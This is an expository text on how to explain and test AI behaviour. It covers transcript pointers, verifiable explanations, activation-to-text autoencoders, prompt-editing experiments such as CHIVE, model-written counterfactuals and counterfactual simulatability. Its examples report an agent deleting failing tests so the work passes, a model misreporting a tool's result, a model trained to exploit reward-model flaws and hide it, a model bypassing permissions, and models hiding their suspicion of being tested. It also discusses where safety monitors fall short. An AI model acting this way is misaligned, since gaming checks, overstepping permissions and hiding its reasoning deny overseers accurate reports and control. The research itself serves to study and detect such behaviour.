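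## Directing the explainee's attention

The refused customer needed a fact that the credit agency had and she didn't. In other cases, the explainee has all the evidence but there is too much of it to read. Suppose a developer leaves an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to fix a program overnight. By morning the program passes its tests, but only because the agent deleted the ones that failed. The transcript, a record of everything the agent wrote and did, has 200 steps, and the developer has time to read 20, so she mostly needs someone to tell her which steps to read.

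For someone with 20 minutes and a long transcript, "Read steps 130 to 149" may be the most useful thing anyone could say, even though it names no cause and leaves out nearly everything that happened. Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation excludes it because they assume the explainee sees everything that follows from what she already knows.

### The value of a pointer

A simple way to measure a pointer's value is to compare the reader's chances of finding the decisive fact with and without it, for the same amount of reading. Suppose that one of the 200 steps is decisive and the developer has time to read 20. If she picks them at random, she has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If she instead reads 20 steps chosen by a pointer that includes the decisive one 60 per cent of the time, her chance rises to 60 per cent. A pointer that includes it only 5 per cent of the time halves her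 chance compared with reading at random.

A narrower pointer leaves part of the budget for reading other steps. If it picks out only 5 steps and is still right 60 per cent of the time, she can also read 15 others, which raises her chance to 63 per cent.

However, few people read a transcript at random. The developer might search for the word "delete" and work backwards from there. If this search finds the decisive step half the time, a pointer that finds it 60 per cent of the time adds only 10 percentage points. The measure also assumes that she will recognise the step when she sees it, which is doubtful if the agent's mistake looks like a sensible decision.

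### Explanations that people can check

People who make decisions with an AI's advice have a similar problem, since they must choose how much of the evidence to examine themselves. Researchers in this field often hope for *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, but explanations have mostly failed to produce it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

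Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation didn't let people check the AI's answer. None of the 24 showed a clear benefit from the explanation. In three, the person and AI together outperformed either alone (complementary performance), but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five combinations, the explanation did allow checking, and all five showed complementary performance. The two groups differ sharply, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when the results were already known. Two of the five successes also involved interactive explanations, which may have helped in other ways.

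Highlighting part of a text can work as an explanation for one task and fail for another. If the question is where Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence in a trusted source is enough to answer it. If the question is whether a film review is positive, an AI can support the wrong answer by highlighting real praise for the special effects in a review that ends by calling the film terrible. To find the error, the reader has to look at what the AI didn't highlight. Highlighting only the evidence for a conclusion can therefore make a wrong conclusion more convincing.

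When checking is easy, even a very inaccurate AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels images correctly only 10 per cent of the time but lets people see immediately whether it is right. Avery, who would get 80 per cent right alone, accepts the AI's correct labels and works out the rest, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent. The developer's 5 per cent pointer was harmful because checking it used up Avery's reading time, whereas spotting this AI's errors takes her almost no time.

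Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets people check the answer. For example, an AI might solve a maze by some strange method and then justify its answer by drawing a path. The path may not show how the AI found the exit, but anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. They accept that faithful explanations may be useful for other purposes, such as debugging.

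*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's suggestions affects people's behaviour. Across five studies, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5 per cent of the time. The studies measured *over-reliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

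In the first study, some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The path reduced over-reliance on hard mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no difference on easy ones (10 by 10). The estimate for medium mazes favoured the highlighted path, but its 95 per cent credible interval included zero (−0.3 to 2.1 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.9 to 2.8 for hard mazes). Vasconcelos and colleagues reason that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of the alternatives. On an easy maze, following the AI's path takes about as much work as finding one's own.

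In the second study, the AI gave its path in words, such as "left, up, right". This contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path on both medium and hard mazes, and it was no lower than with no explanation. The benefit therefore depended on how easily people could see where the path went wrong, as well as on what the explanation contained.

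The other studies point the same way:

- When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw just three wrong answers.
- Among 114 people working on hard mazes, over-reliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.
- In a study of 76 people, participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to use, and on explanations for harder mazes.

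The design was especially favourable to explanations because whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who checked the path carefully would find the error. The developer has no similar guarantee of finding an error in her pointer. If it leads her to the wrong 20 steps, she may see nothing unusual and wrongly conclude that the agent had a good reason for deleting the tests.

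### Interpretability tools as sources of hypotheses

Researchers who study a model's internals have far more to examine than the developer does, because the model computes thousands of numbers for every word or part of a word. A tool can help by suggesting what to investigate, even if the researchers don't trust everything it produces.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool for this purpose, the *natural-language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* turns a target model's activations at one point in a text into a few paragraphs of English, and the *reconstructor* predicts the activations from the English alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Researchers can read these descriptions for ideas about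 why the target model did something.

Four published cases illustrate this use. Three concern Claude Opus 4.6:

- *Switching languages.* The model that answered an English prompt in Russian was an early version of Opus 4.6. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the switch. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found the untranslated answers.
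- *Misreporting a tool's result.* In the case of the ignored calculator result, the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of 491. The descriptions suggested that the model was relying on an answer it had already worked out, and a separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.
- *Planning a rhyme.* The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".
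- *Answer thrashing.* A model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning had reached the right one. The tool suggested that it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tool was needed to come up with these ideas. They described each behaviour without its cause to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times per model. Both models finished training before the paper on autoencoders came out. Another model judged which guess, if any, matched the published cause.

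| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess right | Opus 4.1: right within three | Opus 4.5: first guess right | Opus 4.5: right within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching languages | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreporting a tool's result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

Overall, the first guess was right in 57 of 80 attempts, and one of the first three was right in 74. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the hard part is working out which guess is right.

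The test is small, and people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have helped the models guess the causes. The rhyming case also repeats other researchers' published finding about Claude Haiku 3.5, which the guessing models might have seen in training. Even if a model can guess the cause, a tool may still be useful for ranking the right guess first, which saves some work for someone who would otherwise have to test three ideas.

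Some causes are much harder to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, this version of Haiku put chocolate in recipes because its training documents included a fictional Oxford study in which reward models favoured chocolate. When the agent used the autoencoder on such answers, it found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models, which let it identify the root cause without access to the training data. However, an agent that could search the documents from the first stage of training usually found the fictional study almost at once, and adding the autoencoder gave it no further advantage.

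Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can help find the hidden habits of specially trained models and scan large numbers of transcripts. The second use is becoming more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

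A monitor can usefully direct a reviewer's attention even if most of its alarms are false. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 90 of those and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. About 98 per cent of the 4,086 flagged transcripts are harmless, but a reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts finds misbehaviour about 22 times as often as one who picks transcripts at random.

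A monitor, too, can read only a limited amount. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests by taking descriptions from 50 random points in each response. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, this method detected recognition less often than reading the responses did. The model had sometimes written explicitly that it suspected a test, but only in a short passage of a response thousands of words or word parts long. If such a passage takes up 1 per cent of a response, 50 random points miss it about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing better points would not have fully solved the problem, because even the descriptions right next to the passage showed no sign of recognition.

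### Why a pointer needs a causal test

A description can lead researchers to the right place even when much of it is false. The descriptions of the rhyming couplet included lines that were not in the prompt, but they were right about the rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on general themes than on details, and more on claims that recur at several points in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough to regenerate the activations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with more training the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims from their own tools stayed roughly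 level. Neither result justifies inferring that a description is true because it was useful.

Even a true description may not identify a cause. In the randomNum case, the autoencoder's output included the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max". According to Karvonen and colleagues, this helped an AI agent predict that renaming the parameters would matter. But the phrase only describes how Gemma interpreted the function, not whether that interpretation came from the names, a comment or the rest of the script. The descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed a model's behaviour, and overall the tools didn't help the agent predict the effects of edits.

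Claims about what a model "believed" often depend on a causal claim that nobody has tested. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that bypasses its permissions while its activations suggest that it sees this as legitimate. This evidence is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims based on tools that interpret activations as suggestive until someone tests them by intervention. They note that most of the published case studies from Anthropic's safety reports don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

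The developer should be equally careful. Suppose the pointer leads her to step 137, where the agent read a confusing error message just before it deleted the tests. She could restore the program to its state before that step, then run the agent 30 times with a clear message and 30 times with the original. If the agent deletes the tests equally often either way, the confusing wording didn't cause the deletion, even though the pointer led her straight to it.

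## Testing an explanation by editing the input

The most direct way to test an explanation is to edit the input, as the developer plans to do by rerunning her agent with a clearer error message. If feature X of the input caused a behaviour, changing X should change the behaviour. An investigator can edit X, leave everything else the same and let the model respond again. This requires permission to send the model prompts, but no access to its internals. Because responses to the same prompt vary, the investigator has to collect a batch for each version and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

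### How much of a difference is noise

Suppose the behaviour occurs in a share p₁ of n responses to the original prompt and a share p₂ of n responses to the edited one. The estimated effect of the edit is p₁ − p₂, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to random sampling, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

In the randomNum case, p₁ is 26/30 and p₂ is 1/30, so renaming the parameters had an estimated effect of 83 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.00385 + 0.00107) = 0.07, or 7 points. An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the truth, so the real effect is probably between about 69 and 97 points. The formula is only approximate when a rate is this close to zero, but no reasonable correction would eliminate an effect this large.

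The noise is small here because both rates are near the extremes, where p(1 − p) is small. If both rates are near 50 per cent, 30 responses to each version give a standard error of √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) = 0.13, or 13 points. An edit that has no effect would then appear to shift the rate by 25 points or more about one time in 20, so someone who tried 15 such edits should expect to see nearly one shift that large. The standard error is 22 points with 10 responses to each version and 7 points with 100.

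### Planted cues

Early tests of language models' explanations used features that the researchers had added to the input. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing text that suggested a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, did not mention it. Later work found the same in models trained to reason at length, some of which wrote that they saw no hints in the question while giving the answer that the hint suggested.

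Researchers call a planted piece of text like this a *cue*. Cues are useful because they let researchers know exactly what to remove. If removing the cue changes the answer, the cue helped cause that answer, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

Karvonen and colleagues built a recent version of this test from multiple-choice exam questions and five kinds of cue, including a professor's supposed opinion, a tick beside one option, and a hidden-looking comment that gave the "correct" answer. They sampled ten responses with each cue and ten without it, and kept only questions where the model gave the suggested answer in at least 60 per cent of the cued responses. They counted a cue as influential if it raised the rate of that answer by 50 percentage points or more, and as uninfluential if it changed the rate by 15 percentage points or less. The model agrees with the cue in both groups,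 so agreement alone can't show that the cue influenced the answer.

A weakness of this version is that the cues sometimes point to the right answer, which the model would often have given anyway. An observer who knows the subject can therefore guess that a cue had no influence whenever the answer is correct. Planted cues are also limited more broadly because the researchers choose both the cause and the behaviour in advance, so a model that reliably admits to following professors might still misreport the ordinary causes of its answers.

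### Editing the concepts in a question

The next step was to edit features already in the question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited the candidates' skills and ages, but never their genders. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent, so gender had a large effect on its choice.

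To do this for many questions, Matton and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question, such as the people's ages or what they were doing. GPT-4o then rewrote the question with one concept replaced or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version. Since the questions could have more than two answers, they measured a concept's effect by how far the whole distribution of answers moved, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

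Effect = Σ P(answer | edited) × ln[P(answer | edited) / P(answer | original)].

They averaged this over the different edits to a concept. The effect is zero if the edit leaves the distribution unchanged, and about 0.42 for the swap of the nurses' genders. Their faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between the size of a concept's effect and how often the model's explanations cite it as an influence. Estimates from fifty responses are noisy, so they fitted a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size.

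One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always replied that nobody could tell, and explained that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both models often chose the man who asked for help, although the description was no clearer. The mention of wealth had apparently made them more cautious.

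Swapping the two men's wealth instead, so that the man asking for help was the rich one, made GPT-3.5 more than twice as likely to call him incompetent. Removing a concept and replacing it are therefore separate tests, and the swap alone would not have revealed the models' caution about wealth.

Over 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 had a faithfulness score of 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The 90 per cent credible intervals run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the order could easily be wrong. Individual cases are more informative. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

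### The CHIVE pipeline

Matton and colleagues still had to start from a set of questions with fixed answers. CHIVE, the pipeline behind the randomNum case, starts from ordinary prompts and looks for behaviour that needs explaining. Karvonen and colleagues published it in August 2026. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. About 91 per cent of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and the rest involve tools or special instructions. Each main evaluation run used 4,714 prompts.
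2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. It keeps surprising behaviours that occur in at least 30 per cent of responses. For each one, it writes a yes/no question that can be answered from a single response, such as whether the response treats max as the upper limit. This question then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects a new batch of responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for every response. The agent tests rival explanations as well as its favourite, then writes up its conclusion.
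4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation and checks that each edit matches its description. For evaluation data, the pipeline averages five such scores and keeps investigations that get at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name belongs to a famous streamer, so Gemma might have been recalling a well-known example. But "xqc" also appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the agent changed that default to a made-up name, Gemma stopped looking up "xqc", so it had been copying the default.

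The researchers take up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim states that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. This gap makes noise less likely to produce a wrong label. Suppose an edit's true effect is to lower the rate from 65 to 35 per cent. A single cut-off at 30 points would label the claim true or false with roughly equal probability. With the gap, the measured change reaches 50 points only about 7 per cent of the time and falls to 15 or below about 11 per cent of the time, so the researchers would usually discard the claim.

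The high bar for true claims excludes some real causes. If a behaviour occurs in 30 per cent of responses, even an edit that eliminates it can't lower the rate by 50 points. The starting rate also tends to be slightly too high, because it comes from the same 30 responses used to screen the prompt, and prompts on which the behaviour happened to be unusually common are more likely to pass. A second batch of responses to the unedited prompt would correct this.

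The labels apply only to the edits, because a written explanation goes further than the experiments behind it. In the randomNum case, the agent concluded that names suggesting a range mislead Gemma. But the two pairs of names that produced the error (max and min, upper and lower) are also opposites, and the two pairs that mostly prevented it are not. All four results therefore also fit the explanation that Gemma errs when the names are opposites. This seems less likely, and renaming the parameters hot and cold would test it. The four results would still be correct measurements if the agent's explanation turned out to be wrong, so the labels don't depend on the investigator's skill.

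Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions:

- *Vague causes.* Some behaviours change for no apparent reason, as when small changes to a prompt turn a story's heroine from Sarah into Anna. A judge rates how concrete the proposed mechanism is, and low-rated claims drop out.
- *Effects that depend on exact wording.* Another agent carries out the edit again from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician". The claim stays only if the result is the same.
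- *Confounded edits.* A judge who hasn't seen the results compares the two prompts and flags edits that changed more than one thing.

For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. Filtering these and balancing the numbers of true and false claims left 1,294. The remaining claims describe more clear-cut behaviours than people meet in practice, so success in explaining them may not carry over to behaviours with several causes or no easily stated cause.

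Each investigation in an evaluation run costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator model, or $3,300 for the whole run, not counting running the target model. Verification accounts for $0.75 of the $1.90, mostly because it uses five separate scores, and the researchers think one would probably be enough. A lighter version, with fewer edits and 10 responses per version, costs about $0.90 per investigation.

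### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

The target model can also propose the edit. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give the example of Llama 2 rejecting a CV for a senior software job. They asked it to change at most five words so that it would accept the candidate, and it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. When they gave it the edited CV in a new session, it accepted the candidate. The new session is essential because in the original conversation the model might accept the edited CV only because it had just been asked to produce one it would accept.

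Llama 2's counterfactuals passed this check on film reviews but not on the other tasks in the study. Madsen and colleagues point out that a failure is less informative than a pass, because the model might have passed if the request had been worded differently.

Even a counterfactual that passes this test may reveal little. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties of a counterfactual written by the model itself. It is *valid* if it changes the model's answer as predicted, and *minimal* if no smaller edit would have done so. Finding the smallest edit to ordinary text is practically impossible, so the researchers used simple tables. In one task, models predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There are only 1,920 possible combinations (80 × 24), so the researchers could ask about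 all of them and see exactly where each model's answer changed.

They tested seven models on income, house prices and heart disease:

| | Asked for any counterfactual | Asked for the smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Valid on the income task (average) | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly the smallest valid edit (average over all three tasks) | 3% | 15% |

When the instructions didn't mention the size of the edit, the models made edits that could hardly fail. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46 per cent of cases it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. It correctly predicted that it would call such a house expensive, but the edit doesn't show which feature had made the original house seem cheap. When the instructions called for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little to alter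 their answers.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple reasons for the failures. o3 could compare the sizes of edits perfectly. Llama 3.3 70B's answers varied with the wording of the question, but 91 per cent of its failed edits still failed under all 50 wordings the researchers tried. They also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. Telling the model to do so raised the share of valid edits only from 21 to 23 per cent.

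One study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at editing an input so that its own answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the model's own answer.

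Differences in model size and task help reconcile the two studies. All the open models that Mayne and colleagues tested had at least 27 billion parameters, and much of the improvement in the later study came below that size. On film reviews, with the basic prompt, the share for the Qwen models rose from 17 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 92 per cent at 32 billion, and then only to 94 per cent at 72 billion. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" makes a review more positive to almost any reader, so a model can succeed at that task by knowing English, whereas finding the age at which a particular model changes its prediction of someone's income requires knowledge of that model.

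Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. The edits were usually smaller, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. But the explanations did not become consistently more faithful. Compared with the basic prompt, the new prompt raised the success rate in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in 9, including all 6 that involved Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more.

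### Edits that change more than intended

o3's enormous house is a poor test of any one feature because several changed at once. Edits to ordinary text have the same problem in a less obvious form, since any change in meaning is also a change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of them. That looks like evidence of sensitivity to gender. But when they merely paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1 per cent.

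Some researchers recommend comparing each edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes the same proportion of the text, because larger paraphrases change more answers. They reanalysed an earlier study in which language models' medical advice had seemed sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases, only 5 were statistically significant. All 5 involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations, to the input of the smaller of two models.

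The standard error formula accounts for variation among responses to the same prompt, but not for a model's sensitivity to rewording. In the reanalysis, 14 of 24 effects were larger than random sampling would produce, but 12 of those 14 disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

The stricter comparison can still detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer 87 per cent of the time, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. However, the reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly. An edit that changes the answer no more often than a paraphrase could therefore still have a real effect.

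Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. Yang and colleagues asked models whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed Qwen3-32B's answer only 0.7 points more often than a paraphrase did. Yet changing a man into a woman consistently shifted the model away from "professor", though usually by too little to change its answer.

In the randomNum experiment, renaming the parameters to upper and lower changed the same places in the script as renaming them to a and b. But upper and lower still suggested a range, and Gemma kept making the mistake. Renaming alone therefore does not explain why the error nearly disappeared with a and b.

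When a language model writes the edits, it may also simply do the job badly. Matton and colleagues give several examples from GPT-4o:

| Intended edit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Swap the races of a Black man and a White woman | The edit swapped their genders too |
| Remove a patient's temperature, blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate | The patient's body mass index disappeared as well |
| Remove a patient's gender | "Man" disappeared, but "he" and "his" remained |
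| Remove the result of an ultrasound scan | The question still asked about "this adnexal mass", which the scan had found |

More precise instructions can prevent some of these errors. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives its editing model the example of "a gay man", where changing the gender should produce "a gay woman" and changing the sexual orientation should produce "a straight man". The editing model must also comment on whether the result is coherent, though it may not notice when it has made a bad edit.

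Editing one feature of an input sometimes means that another should change too. Suppose an investigator edits a smoker's medical record to say that the patient has never smoked, but the record also mentions a chronic cough, which smoking may have caused. Leaving the cough in place tests how the model responds to the statement about smoking, while removing it comes closer to testing how the model would treat the same patient if they had never smoked. *LIBERTy* (2026) calls features like the cough *mediators* and lets them vary when measuring the total effect of a change. It holds *confounders* fixed. These are features that influence the edited one, as the patient's age might influence whether they smoke. An explanation should make clear whether it describes the total effect or only the model's response to the edited statement.

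### Unnatural text and backup causes

As the question about the missing scan result shows, a model may also change its answer because the question no longer makes sense. To reduce this risk in tests that remove words, Madsen and colleagues replaced each word with "REDACTED", so that the sentences stayed grammatical. They also told the model to expect such labels and let it answer "unknown". But a film review full of redactions is still odd, and the model may treat it differently from a normal one.

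An edit can also fail to change the behaviour even though the feature matters. If the patient's record still says "he", the model can work out the gender without the word "man". There may also be two separate causes, each enough to produce the behaviour on its own. Matton and colleagues accept that their method fails in some cases where concepts are correlated, and suggest editing several concepts together. However, the number of edits grows quickly. Ten candidate causes need 10 single edits but 45 edits to cover every pair, which means 1,350 more responses at 30 per edit. Covering every combination would take over a thousand versions of the prompt.

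A large effect is therefore easier to interpret than a small one. If a clean edit changes the behaviour, the edited feature makes a difference in that prompt, but if the behaviour stays the same, the feature may be irrelevant or another feature may produce the same behaviour without it. CHIVE's false labels are correct in either case, because they record only that a particular edit made little difference, not that the edited feature wasn't a cause.

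### Behaviours with no clean edit

Some explanations refer to a state of the model rather than to particular words in the prompt. An important example is the explanation that a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. If that is true, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use. But the suspicion isn't text in the prompt, so an investigator can't simply delete it. Making the situation more realistic usually changes the task too, and asking the model whether it suspects a test introduces the idea.

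A model may also suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

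To study such suspicions, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and not to mention the belief in its reasoning. They could then add a sentence to the instructions saying that the conversation was a test, and see how often the sign appeared:

| Prompts | Sign appears without the sentence | Sign appears with the sentence |
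|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Office scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Given these figures, adding the sentence to the prompts can mislead an investigator. If the model then refused more of the harmful requests, that would show that telling it about a test affects its behaviour, but not that suspicion explained its refusals on the original prompts, where the sign appeared only 5 per cent of the time. On the exam questions, the model nearly always suspects a test already, so adding the sentence would change little even if suspicion strongly affected its answers. Telling the model that it is not being tested would help only if the model believed it.

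An ordinary model has no sign to show which of these situations applies. Even the trained sign hardly ever appeared in the office scenarios, and the figures don't show whether the model disbelieved the sentence or had not learned to use the sign in that kind of task. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's activations, and none was reliable.

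## Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

An edit shows what happens under one change to the input, while a good explanation, on Woodward's account, answers what-if questions about many. A programmer who understands why Gemma misstates the range of randomNum should be able to predict, without running anything, that renaming the parameters "highest" and "lowest" probably won't cure the mistake. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation supports such predictions. Researchers measure it roughly like this:

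1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers alter the question.
3. A *simulator*, which can be a person or another model, reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, then predicts how the target model will answer the altered question.
4. The target model answers the altered question in a new session, and the researchers compare its answer with the prediction.

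The simulator has to predict the target model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the target model would answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", the right prediction is "yes".

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to explanations that language models write freely. In its main example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says the opposite. The explanation is factually correct and makes sense, yet it gives the reader a false idea of how GPT-4 answers such questions.

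For each explanation, a language model wrote several altered questions, and human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each. The researchers discarded the questions for which it implied none, then calculated two scores from the rest:

- *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the implied answer matches the target model's actual answer. If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the target model agrees on six, its precision is 75 per cent.
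- *Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. "Humans do not eat meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not eat pork", because it implies answers to a wider variety of questions.

The explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent when there were two possible answers. Reasoning written before the answer was not much more precise than an explanation written afterwards. Precision also didn't correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make them more precise.

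It isn't always clear what an explanation implies. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the same comparison of lifespans would answer it. Others thought it implied nothing, because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told annotators to follow the explanation where it was relevant and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge. A model can therefore lose points for being wrong about turtles even if it compares lifespans the way its explanation describes.

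### Baselines and leaks

A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted without the explanation. Suppose a model keeps its original answer on 75 per cent of the altered questions. A simulator that ignores the explanation and always predicts the original answer is right 75 per cent of the time, so an explanation that raises this to 80 per cent has added only 5 percentage points.

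To check their method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, which cut precision from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. The score can therefore distinguish a reasonable explanation from a perverse one, but it doesn't show that the reasonable explanation gave anyone information they couldn't have guessed. Later studies have the simulator make each prediction with and without the explanation, and report the difference, or *uplift*.

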